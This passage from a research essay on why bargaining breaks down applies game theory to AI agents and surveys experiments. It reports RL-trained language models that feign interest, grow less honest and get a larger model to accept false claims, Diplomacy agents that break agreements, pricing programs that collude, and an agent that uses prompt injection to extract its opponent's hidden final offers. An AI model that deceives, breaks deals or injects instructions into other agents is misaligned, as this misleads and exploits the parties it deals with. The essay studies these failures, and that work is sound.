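About 44% of worthwhile trades fail in this way. These are the least valuable trades, so they account for only about 16% of the possible gains. An outsider would have to contribute 1/6 per negotiation to make every worthwhile trade happen, which is as much as the buyer and seller would together gain per negotiation on average.

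The theorem does not hold in every setting. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which each side has only two possible values and every worthwhile trade happens at a fixed price. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) drops their assumption that money adds to or subtracts from each side's payoff, and shows that full efficiency is then possible if private information does not affect the payoffs too strongly. An agent that maximises value minus price satisfies the original assumption, so the 2015 result does not apply to it.

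### Deals that one side would later break

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one of them would later have a reason to break a deal. Suppose A and B have a prize worth 1 to divide this year and another next year. A would win a fight with probability 0.2 this year but 0.9 next year. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the winner of a fight this year takes both prizes.

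If B fights now, it expects 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, A can demand everything next year, because B would then expect only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 from a fight. The most A can offer B for waiting is all of this year's prize, which is worth 1, so B attacks now. Both would do better if B received 0.8 each year, since B would get 1.6 instead of 1.5 and A would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But A would have no reason to keep to that division next year.

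Fearon stresses that a declining side can attack because of the peace terms it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't fear that the rival will attack later.

An advantage from striking first can have the same effect. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first but only 0.45 if B did, with costs of 0.1 each as before. A will keep the peace only if it gets at least 0.6, and B only if A gets at most 0.55. No division meets both conditions, although both sides would still prefer a peace that someone could enforce.

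A concession can also create a commitment problem if it strengthens the side that receives it. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use the advantage to demand more. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all these cases. He also argued that private information explains long conflicts poorly, because after years of fighting the two sides usually know each other well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years.

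For AI agents, the outcome depends on what they can bind themselves to do. If A could verifiably limit its own future demands, B would have less reason to attack, though the same ability would help A make threats. Purchasing agents have an advantage over states because courts can enforce their companies' contracts. But power could shift quickly. Goldstein cites sudden jumps in ability as developers add data and computing power, and the possibility that AI systems will improve themselves.

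### Stakes that cannot be divided

Fearon found indivisible stakes less convincing as an explanation. Two princes cannot both sit on one throne, but rivals can usually compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. They can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia leaders, for example, appear to have avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts.

If the prize, worth 1, is an exclusive contract, a lottery that gives A a 60% chance of winning it is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Each gains 0.1 compared with fighting. However, if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it could still expect 0.5 from a fight. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as another commitment problem. Software agents could run such a lottery easily, but they would still need a way to hold the loser to the result.

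A badly chosen objective can make an agent treat a divisible prize as indivisible. Suppose that company A's agent scores 1 if A ends up with at least 0.8 after costs, and 0 otherwise. B will not concede that much, because it expects 0.3 from a fight. A's agent therefore prefers to fight, which gives it a 60% chance of scoring 1. But A expects only 0.5 from the fight and would be better off with a settlement of 0.6.

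### Costs that build up over time

In the models above, the sides settle or fight at a single moment. In many disputes, each side instead loses a little more every day until one gives up. Suppose the manufacturer will give the whole rebate of 10 to whichever company keeps its claim open longer, and each company pays 1 a day while both claims are open. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a model the biologist John Maynard Smith introduced in the 1970s to describe contests between animals.

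Let V be the value of the prize, here 10, and c each company's daily cost, here 1. Company A will hold out a moment longer only if the chance that company B gives up in that moment, multiplied by V, covers A's cost of waiting. If both follow the same strategy, this condition holds when each gives up at the rate c/V, or one-tenth per day. The contest ends when either gives up, so it ends at a rate of two-tenths per day and lasts 5 days on average. The companies' combined costs average 10, the full value of the prize. Each can therefore expect to gain nothing, and both would have done better to agree at the start on any split that gave each a share.

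Some contests last much longer than the average. About 37% go on for more than 5 days, by which time the combined costs exceed the prize. About 14% last more than 10 days, and then even the winner loses money. (There are also equilibria in which one side gives up immediately because it expects the other never to do so.)

Past losses do not make the agents more willing to stop. On the eighth day, the money A has already spent is gone whether A stays or leaves, so its choice is the same as on the first day. The economist Martin Shubik illustrated this trap in 1971 with the dollar auction. The highest bidder wins a dollar, but the second-highest bidder must also pay its bid and gets nothing.

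Suppose that A and B are bidding for a dollar, and both must pay their last bids whoever wins. A has bid 90 cents and B has bid 95. If A stops, it loses 90 cents, but if it bids a dollar and B stops, it breaks even. B would then lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if it won with a bid of $1.05. With bids rising in steps of 5 cents, each new bid adds 10 cents to what the bidder must pay, and the bidder wins the dollar if the other side stops. Even a bidder that plans only one more bid should make it if the chance that the other will stop is above one in ten. This holds whether the bids stand at 90 cents or 9 dollars. Shubik noted that people could end up paying far more than a dollar.

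An agent that correctly ignores past losses can therefore keep bidding long after the contest has become a disaster for its principal. The principal could cap the agent's total spending, but a rival that knew the cap and had more money could outlast the agent. Foresight offers better protection. The political scientist Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that if both bidders have known, limited budgets and reason perfectly, the first to bid can keep the other out with a single bid. The two could also agree beforehand that only one will bid and that they will share the dollar.

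### Brinkmanship and spirals

Some threats are too destructive to be believed. Schelling argued that a side can still exert pressure through a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which it starts or continues something that might get out of control, rather than promising to cause a disaster. Brinkmanship is the deliberate use of this shared risk to make the other side give way.

Suppose the two companies dispute a concession worth 2, and each would lose 40 if their shared warehouse system collapsed. Neither would cause a collapse on purpose, but both keep overloading the system while the dispute continues, which creates a 1% risk of collapse each day. Each company's expected loss from that risk is 0.4 a day, so the dispute is a war of attrition in which holding out exposes both sides to risk. Each gives way at a rate of 0.4/2, or 0.2 per day, and the chance that the system collapses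 first is about 2.4%.

This calculation assumes that the agents judge the danger correctly. If the true daily risk is 5% but both agents believe it is 1%, they will hold out as long as they would if it were 1%, and the chance of collapse rises to about 11%. An agent whose payoff function omits most of the damage will also hold out too long. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* warns that losses from failed bargaining could grow massively as the parties become more capable.

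Conflicts can also escalate when neither side intends to threaten the other. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, the political scientist Robert Jervis described a spiral in which each side takes steps to protect itself, and the other reads those steps as hostile and responds in kind.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A plans to withhold their shared delivery data. B then discovers that A has made a private copy. A hostile agent would always make one, but a cautious agent would do so half the time, so B should raise its estimate to about 18%. If B wrongly assumes that a cautious agent would do so only 10% of the time, its estimate rises to 53%. B may then restrict A's access to the data. A made the copy only as a backup, so it may take the restriction as an unprovoked attack.

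Fearon objected that this kind of account is incomplete unless it explains why the two sides cannot clear up the misunderstanding. One possible explanation is that a hostile A would also claim to be making a backup, so B has little reason to believe A.

A spiral grows if each response is stronger than the move before it and dies out if each is weaker. If each response is 20% larger than the previous move, the tenth is about six times the size of the original move, and if each is 20% smaller, the tenth is about a tenth of the original. Hammond and colleagues warn that feedback between fast automated systems can leave people little time to intervene. A simple payoff maximiser would not overreact out of anger, but it could still misjudge the other side's intentions. Researchers can use crisis simulations to test whether language models overreact or misjudge intentions.

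### When breakdown should become more or less common

Models of this kind are better suited to predicting how often bargaining fails than which negotiation will fail. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likens the start of an individual war to a coin toss. Researchers can run the same dispute between AI agents many times and compare failure rates. If other conditions stay the same, they should find the following:

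- Breakdown becomes more common when agents have private information about their costs or values, and less common when they can prove those facts.
- A deadline that leaves time for only one offer increases the risk of impasse. More time allows a second offer, but it also allows agents to hold out longer, so the cost of delay may rise even as more talks end in a deal.
- The power to commit increases breakdown when both agents can bind themselves before seeing what the other has done. It reduces breakdown when they use it to guarantee a deal.
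- Fights become more common when one side's power is about to grow quickly or when striking first brings a large advantage. They become less common when a third party enforces agreements.
- A higher cost of fighting makes the side that proposes the deal more cautious. In the tough-or-weak case, raising B's cost from 0.1 to 0.3 means that B makes the risky offer only if the chance that A is tough is below about 0.43, instead of 0.6.
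- If private information is the main cause, fights should become rarer as the agents learn about each other. If the cause is an inability to commit, fights should continue even when both have full information.

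## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning on their own payoff

The models discussed so far assume agents that know the game and can calculate a best reply. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn by trial and error which actions earn more. In the rebate case, A could keep an estimate of what each demand earns. If its estimate for demanding 7 is 3 and B accepts the demand, A might move the estimate a tenth of the way towards 7, to 3.4. Over many rounds, A increasingly chooses the demands with the highest estimates, while still trying others at random. It learns to hold out or punish regularly only if doing so increases its payoff during training.

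A single learner in an unchanging environment can find the best policy this way, but there is no general guarantee once B is learning too. Suppose B always accepts a demand of 5 and at first accepts a demand of 7 half the time. Demanding 7 then earns A 3.5 on average, so A should demand 5. If B learns that 3 is better than nothing and starts accepting 7 90% of the time, demanding 7 earns A 6.3 on average and A should switch. That switch changes what B should learn next, so the best policy for each agent keeps changing.

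### Negotiating for points

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), an early test with written language from Facebook's AI laboratory, collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided a few books, hats and balls. Each person's values for the whole set added up to 10, neither could see the other's values, and both scored 0 without a deal. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues, then used reinforcement learning to raise the network's score against a fixed copy of the imitator. When both copies learned, their language drifted away from human language. Some versions also planned ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of each, and sending the message with the best expected score.

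The researchers then had the agents negotiate with people. These average scores count a failed negotiation as 0:

| Agent | Agent's score | Person's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

When the agent with both methods reached a deal with a person, it scored 8.0, compared with 6.2 for the imitator. But it reached so many fewer deals that its overall average was slightly lower than the imitator's, and the two sides' combined score fell from 10.5 to 8.8. Its dialogues with people were longer, at 7.2 turns instead of 5.3. Against the imitator, the same agent had scored 8.3 and reached a deal 94.4% of the time. It had learned to repeat a demand until the other side gave in, which worked on the imitator, but people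 often preferred to walk away with nothing.

Lewis and colleagues also found many cases in which an agent feigned interest in an item. In one, the agent asked for books that were worth nothing to it, later gave them up as a concession, and finished with the full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the training data were generally honest. The payoff function counted only points, so it did not penalise the agent for misleading the other side.

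Researchers have since applied the same approach to large language models. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to trade cheap goods such as rice and soap. In each round, both agents sent a message and a price, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's bid reached or exceeded the seller's price. The item was always worth more to the buyer than to the seller, so both could gain from a deal. The trained agent's reward was its share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal.

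When only the buyer learned, it lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus under its training conditions. A trained seller raised the price by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the more aggressive method, the untrained buyer paid more on average than the item was worth to it. A second language model rated the agents' honesty from 0 to 4. Trained buyers' ratings fell by 0.35, and trained sellers' ratings fell by up to 0.72.

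Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. After training, the agents bargained harder, were less honest and closed fewer deals. Prices settled in the seller's favour, and the total gains from trade fell by up to 14% of the available surplus. The agents' messages stayed bland while their price offers moved past the other side's limit, so a person who read only the messages could have missed much of the change. The study trained a single small model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the honesty ratings depend on the model that gave them.

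Two other studies found harder bargaining. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) trained small models on several negotiation tasks. In a task based on Craigslist sales, the untrained buyer revealed its own target price in 52.7% of its messages and often conceded too much. After reinforcement learning, 13.3% of the buyer's messages contained phrases such as "final offer" or "firm limit". These phrases are commitments in Schelling's sense only if something stops the agent from making another offer. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reported that a trained 30-billion-parameter model captured more than twice as much surplus as larger general models, including GPT-5.4.

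Training an agent on its own payoff does not always make it refuse more deals. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made the agent less willing to walk away from bad deals. The reward was zero both when the agent rightly refused a deal and when it accepted one that lost money, so it had no incentive to refuse. In the experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, by contrast, a losing deal scored below zero. An agent's readiness to refuse can therefore depend on how the designer scores losing deals, even when the stated aim is the same.

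### Removing a rival

These negotiators could hurt the other side only by misleading it or refusing to deal. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gave agents a way to attack. In its game Gathering, two agents moved around a grid and collected apples worth 1 point each, which grew back after a delay. Each agent could also fire a beam, and two hits removed the rival from the game for a set time. A hit earned no points, so the only reason to fire was to collect apples without competition.

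Each agent trained its own neural network and treated the other agent as part of the environment. After 40 million steps, agents fired more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed the rival for longer. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive, because removing a rival brings in more apples only later. Larger networks also produced more aggression, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples.

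The researchers then paired aggressive and peaceful agents and recorded their payoffs. Where the incentives formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each side does better by defecting (here, attacking) whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. In a standard version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 0.

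Gathering shows that a narrow objective can lead to harm even when harm is not part of the reward. But the agents could not communicate or make a deal, so they attacked without making threats.

### Punishing price cuts

A threat is conditional, unlike the attacks in Gathering. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found signs of conditional punishment in simulated markets. Two competing firms each used a simple reinforcement-learning program to choose among 15 prices, and each program could see both firms' last prices. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings, usually stopping a session once neither program had changed its policy for 100,000 periods.

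They measured success by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 when the firms earn as much as a monopoly. Across the settings tested, Δ averaged between 70% and 90%, although the programs could not communicate and were not instructed to keep prices high. If one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and prices then gradually returned to their earlier level.

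A brief punishment can deter a price cut. Suppose each firm earns 10 per period at high prices, 15 in a period when it alone undercuts, and 4 in a period of punishment. Undercutting gains a firm 5 now but costs it 6 in the next period, when it is punished. At the study's usual discount factor of 0.95, that later loss counts as 5.7, which is more than the gain, so the firm would keep its price high. At a discount factor of 0.35, even permanent punishment would count as a loss of only about 3.2, and the firm would undercut.

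The simulations broadly followed this logic. When the researchers reduced the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and rounding to the 15 available prices could account for about 12 of those 16 percentage points. The gain was also small when the programs could not remember past prices and so could not punish a price cut.

No program announced what it would do, so this was not quite a threat, and it was not fully credible in the strict game-theoretic sense. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, both programs were playing a best response in about half the sessions. They almost never had a plan that was optimal in every situation, although on average their choices lost them less than 2% of the achievable payoff.

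Later work has disputed whether punishment keeps the prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reviews evidence that programs can cut prices and then return to high ones without following a real punishment strategy. Another possible explanation for the high prices is that the learners make related errors in estimating what low prices would earn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that deploying a pricing algorithm is itself a commitment, which can raise prices even if the algorithm never punishes anyone. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which learning programs keep prices high with punishment and conditions under which they do so without it.

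*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) supports the original interpretation, that pricing programs keep prices high by punishing price cuts. It tested whether a one-period price cut would be profitable, which helps distinguish programs that punish from those that always charge high prices. The punishment persisted when the training settings were changed by more than a factor of ten. The evidence that such programs can learn to charge high prices is stronger than the evidence that punishment is the cause.

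Slow learning is another limit. With mid-range settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years if a firm changed its price once an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, however.

### Breaking agreements in Diplomacy

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied agents that, unlike the pricing programs, could make promises. They played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory and need one another's help to gain it. The agents had already learned to play without communicating, and could now agree on their next moves. They looked for deals by simulating possible moves and applying Nash's bargaining solution. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.49 times as often as those that could not.

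The researchers then allowed agents to break their agreements. One type simply ignored them, and a more sophisticated type chose its best move assuming its partner would keep the deal. The sophisticated type won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their agreements.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with any player that had broken an agreement. Others sanctioned the deviator by maximising their own chance of winning minus the deviator's for the rest of the game. When sanctioning agents outnumbered the sophisticated deviators, the deviators won much less often than the sanctioning agents. The researchers wrote this punishment into the agents' objective.

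They then tuned a deviator to do as well as possible against six sanctioning agents. It learned to wait until breaking an agreement would bring a large immediate gain and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. It kept 99.7% to 99.8% of its agreements, depending on the negotiation protocol. In games where it broke one, it first did so on average on turn 82 or 93, and those games lasted an average of 101 or 110 turns. Overall, it won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than a sanctioning agent.

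Sanctions therefore made honesty the better policy for most of the game, but only while the other players could still punish effectively. The deviator's learning was very limited, since the researchers adjusted only two thresholds and kept its playing skills fixed. Sanctions also disadvantage the agents that impose them when many others break agreements, and the sanctioning population was close to an equilibrium but not at one. An agent that kept learning might therefore stop punishing others or begin to break its own agreements.

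### Opponent shaping

In another approach, opponent shaping, an agent takes into account how its behaviour changes what the other agent learns. The agent still maximises only its own payoff, but retaliation can increase that payoff, so the designer does not have to add a preference for punishing.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, cooperating always costs an agent 1 point and gives the other 3. Suppose A and B play it repeatedly. A cooperates with probability p after B has cooperated, and with probability q after B has defected. If B cooperates now, it loses 1 point but raises the chance that A will cooperate next time by p − q. With a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating pays for B if:

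0.9 × 3 × (p − q) > 1

The gap between p and q must therefore be more than about 0.37. If A is an ordinary learner, it treats B's current policy as fixed. Unless B already responds to A's moves, cooperating only lowers A's payoff by a point, so A reduces both probabilities. The gap disappears, B also learns to defect, and each gets 1 per round instead of 3.

Foerster and colleagues proposed an alternative called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017). If θA and θB are the numbers that determine the two agents' policies, A updates its own policy as follows:

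1. A predicts B's next learning step, ΔθB. It assumes that B will adjust θB in the direction that most increases B's payoff against A's current policy.
2. A calculates its own payoff after that step, VA(θA, θB + ΔθB).
3. A changes θA to increase this payoff, taking into account that θA also affects ΔθB.

In the example, A now has a reason to keep p high and q low, because B will then learn to cooperate, which is worth 3 points per round to A. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes how LOLA agents learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other side's last move.

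LOLA has a weakness that resembles the game of chicken. Each agent assumes that the other is an ordinary learner that it can influence, and *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" when the other is trying to do the same. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traced failures to agents that pushed ahead to enforce compliance, expecting their opponent to adjust. LOLA is also impractical for language models because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

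Later methods avoided the full calculation. *LOQA* (2024) focused on influencing the opponent's estimates of what its actions are worth. Duque and colleagues simplified this further in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Their rule uses the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average result in the same situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. Advantage Alignment replaces A's advantage with:

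a + βγ · S · b

Here, a and b are the advantages of the current action for A and B, and S is a sum of A's earlier advantages, weighted towards recent ones. The number β sets the strength of the shaping, and γ is the discount factor.

Suppose βγ = 1 and A can grab some coins, which would give a = 1 and b = −2. If A has recently done well (S = 1), the total is 1 − 2 = −1, so A becomes less likely to grab them. If A has recently done badly (S = −1), the total is 1 + 2 = 3, so A becomes more likely to grab them.

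The rule works because B's estimate of an action includes the payoffs that follow it. If B behaves generously and A then does something that benefits B, B learns that generosity raises its own payoff. A values B's payoff only as a way to influence B's behaviour, whereas an agent with a positive other-regarding weight would value it whatever B had done.

### Opponent shaping with language models

The agents in Gathering had learned from scratch, whereas language models might keep cooperative habits learned from human writing. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models in three games. Each model trained against itself with ordinary reinforcement learning, and each side sought only its own reward. All the models ended up playing greedily in all three games, although some had cooperated more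 at first.

In the game Trust-and-Split, two agents divided ten coins in each round. A coin was worth 10 points to one agent and 1 to the other, depending on their private hands of rock, paper or scissors. The agents exchanged messages, and then each named the number of coins it wanted. If they asked for more than ten in total, the game divided the coins in proportion to their requests. The best joint policy was to give all ten coins to whichever agent valued them more, which would earn each agent an average of 50 points per round. Agents trained in the ordinary way told the truth about their hands, but each demanded all ten coins, so they got five each and averaged 27.5 points.

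Deception appeared when the opponent could not learn. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a larger OpenAI model set to use little reasoning. The agent learned to exploit the larger model, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that the agent therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted these claims.

The researchers also trained a Qwen model with Advantage Alignment from eight random starting points. These agents averaged 41.6 points with each other in Trust-and-Split. Against greedy agents, they averaged 26.2 while their opponents got 30.0, so greed brought only a small advantage. Agents trained to maximise the two sides' combined reward averaged 49.9 with each other but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which got 50.6. When a new agent trained against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent, it learned to cooperate because greed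 led to retaliation.

Two of the eight training runs with this method still ended in greedy play. The agents also exploited unconditional cooperators, scoring 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1 in Trust-and-Split, as one might expect from an objective that counts only their own payoff. Training required access to the other agent's rewards, but the finished agent did not need it. Two companies could supply this information in a joint simulation, but rivals might refuse to share it. With the same settings, all three runs on Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed output.

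### What small games can show

Small games let researchers change one condition and repeat the same conflict many times. When Piche and colleagues removed only the shaping term from the method, the agents became greedy in all three runs. In a real negotiation, it would be much harder to show that one part of an agent's training had caused its behaviour.

Small games can also show effects that a payoff table misses. Leibo and colleagues studied a second game, Wolfpack, in which two agents hunt prey and earn more if they catch it together. Larger networks made agents more cooperative in Wolfpack but more aggressive in Gathering, although both games can have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. In each game, the larger networks were better at learning the behaviour that required more coordination. Greater ability therefore does not consistently make agents more cooperative or more aggressive.

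The rules of a game limit which failures can occur. Trust-and-Split always divides the coins, so agents cannot reach an impasse. The trading game that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used always offers a worthwhile deal, so it does not test whether an agent walks away when it should. None of these experiments included an outside court or gave agents a business relationship to protect, either of which could make aggression less attractive.

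The choice of opponents also matters. The agents that Lewis and colleagues trained looked successful until they met people who walked away, and an agent trained against a single language model may learn only that model's weaknesses. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* proposes training against a variety of models or earlier versions of the agent. Most of these experiments involved only two agents, but *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups, with a separate term in its formula for each of the other agents.

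## Experiments with language models that negotiate prices and contracts

A company can write a prompt for an existing language model instead of training an agent on a reward. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition between such prompts. In it, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents, and the resulting 451 agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. The study later appeared in the journal PNAS (MIT Sloan, 2026).

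### A competition between prompts

Every agent in the competition negotiated twice with every other agent in several exercises. In the final round, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Any gain for the buyer of the chair was a loss for the seller. The contracts covered several issues, so the two sides could increase their combined gain by trading concessions. For example, a tenant who cares most about the moving date might accept a higher rent in return for moving early.

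The researchers recorded whether the agents reached a deal, how much value each claimed for itself, how much the two created together, and how satisfied the other side was. Because the negotiators were programs, AI agents also produced the satisfaction ratings. In a separate check, such ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.576, a fairly strong but far from perfect match.

GPT-4.5 scored each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm or forceful and arguing for one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both.

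Across all negotiations, including those that ended without a deal, warmer agents claimed more value in the price exercises (p = 0.012) and earned more points in the contract exercises (p < 0.001). They also created more joint value in the contracts and left the other side more satisfied. More dominant agents claimed more value in the price exercises (p < 0.001).

In completed deals, however, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, while more dominant agents earned more than less dominant ones. Warmer agents therefore did better overall because they reached more deals.

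In the rebate case, for example, suppose a warm agent keeps 4.5 of the 10 and reaches a deal 95% of the time, for an average of about 4.3. A tougher agent keeps 6 but reaches a deal only 65% of the time, for an average of 3.9. The tougher agent would average more than the warm one if its deal rate were above about 71%.

Given the p-values, chance alone is unlikely to explain these patterns, but p-values do not measure the size of an effect, and with so many negotiations even a small one could be statistically significant. Participants also chose how warm to make their agents, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully participants wrote them. The evidence that dominance increases the risk of impasse is less clear. Vaccaro and her co-authors conclude that it does, but they also report that dominance had no significant effect on outcomes other than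 value claimed.

In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, expressed gratitude more often and used more positive language. All three habits were associated with reaching a deal, which may partly explain how warmth worked. Dominant agents had longer conversations, and long conversations were associated with impasse.

In Nash's and Rubinstein's models, a friendly tone makes no difference, because payoffs depend only on the terms of the deal. These negotiations were also one-off, so the agents had no reputation to protect. If warmth itself raised the deal rate, the opposing agents were responding to something a strict payoff maximiser would ignore.

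### Ruthless agents and hidden instructions

One participant wrote a prompt that comes close to a narrow objective. The participant instructed the agent, called "The Art of the Deal", to win by ruthless tactics and wrote that "fairness or perception does not matter". According to MIT Sloan, other agents routinely walked away from it. It reached so many impasses that it also struggled to claim value, its only goal.

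Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport above all else and to behave as a therapist rather than a negotiator. It also had instructions to use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and satisfying the other side. Its concern for the other agent was a means to a larger payoff, much like the generosity of agents trained by opponent shaping.

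The difference between these two agents fits the game of chicken described earlier, in which insisting helps an agent only if the other side gives way often enough. But the two agents' prompts differed in many respects. The competition also ranked agents partly on the other side's satisfaction, which gave participants a reason to make their agents pleasant, though the results for points and deal rates do not depend on that ranking.

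"Inject+Voss" claimed value in a way that has no counterpart in human bargaining. It used prompt injection, writing a message that another language model mistakes for an instruction from its operator. The message asked the other agent to list three offers, from its opening offer to its best and final one, and promised that the answers would stay hidden, but Inject+Voss read them. Whenever the other agent proposed worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept those terms, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss.

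This agent was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the other side's satisfaction. Its success also shows how poorly some opponents protected their own payoffs. An agent that reveals its final offer gives away private information it could have used to hold out for more.

The overall winner, "NegoMate", relied on preparation. Its prompt made it work out its priorities, the other side's likely aims and when to walk away, and keep this reasoning hidden. It earned the most points in the contract exercises, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, and had the second-highest satisfaction rating. In negotiations over several issues, an agent can gain a lot for itself by finding terms that one side can grant with little loss and the other values highly.

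### A payoff maximiser and a prompted model in the same game

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with two language models and a program that simply calculated the best offer, a kind of agent the competition did not include. All of them played the same trading game from the same starting positions.

Each game had two, three or four colours of chips, and each of the three players began with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00. Suppose a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another. If the first player trades it to the second for a green chip, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. The players took turns to propose trades, with nine proposals in each game. People received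 their gains in real money.

The program was a Bayesian agent, so it assigned probabilities to the other players' possible values and revised them after every reply. It proposed the trade with the highest expected gain, which is its own gain multiplied by the probability that someone would accept. For example, it would propose a trade that gains $3 with a 40% chance of acceptance (an expected gain of $1.20) over one that gains $1 with a 90% chance (an expected gain of $0.90). It accepted any offer from another player that left it better off.

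Qian and her co-authors measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest possible gain:

| Players | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Bayesian agents | 74–80% |
| People and GPT-4o | 54–69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42–45% |

The ranges cover the versions with different numbers of colours. With three colours, GPT-4o reached 62% and people reached 59%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes five for one, and proposed more trades that would have lost them money than people did. Other copies of the same model readily accepted these offers.

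The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave, and the others frequently refused. These refusals differed from the walkouts in the MIT competition. A Bayesian agent accepts any profitable trade it has the chips for, so a refusal meant that the proposer had asked for too much or had misjudged what the other players valued. Each refusal used up one of the group's turns and gave the proposer information for its next offer. In a negotiation with only one chance to make an offer, asking for as much would sometimes have lost the whole deal.

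Three Bayesian agents, each maximising its own gain, created more joint value than three accommodating language models. This is consistent with the theory for agents that cannot commit themselves, because none of the Bayesian agents could bind itself to a demand or punish a refusal. However, each group contained only one kind of player. People might have rejected the Bayesian agents' lopsided offers even when accepting was profitable, as they did with the stubborn agents that Lewis and colleagues trained.

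The models' generosity also hurt their own results. GPT-4o often traded early and then lacked the chips for a better trade later. Asking the models to draft several proposals and choose among them made little difference. Qian and colleagues suggest that training on helpful dialogues may have made the models accommodating, but their experiment does not test this explanation. A model can make the same generous offer because it is inclined to agree or because it has miscalculated.

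### How newer models bargain

Both language models in that comparison date from 2024, but newer ones still reach agreement very often. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max in 1,440 supply-chain negotiations and reports that all of them ended in a deal. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), models ran a simulated online business and bought goods from suppliers. Every model reached a deal in at least 96% of the negotiations it finished with honest suppliers, a figure that excludes the 10.9% of sessions that a model started and never returned to.

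The models differed more in the terms they obtained. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range on average and Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. No model pushed prices down to the supplier's cost. The choice of model mattered about four times as much as the supplier's bargaining style.

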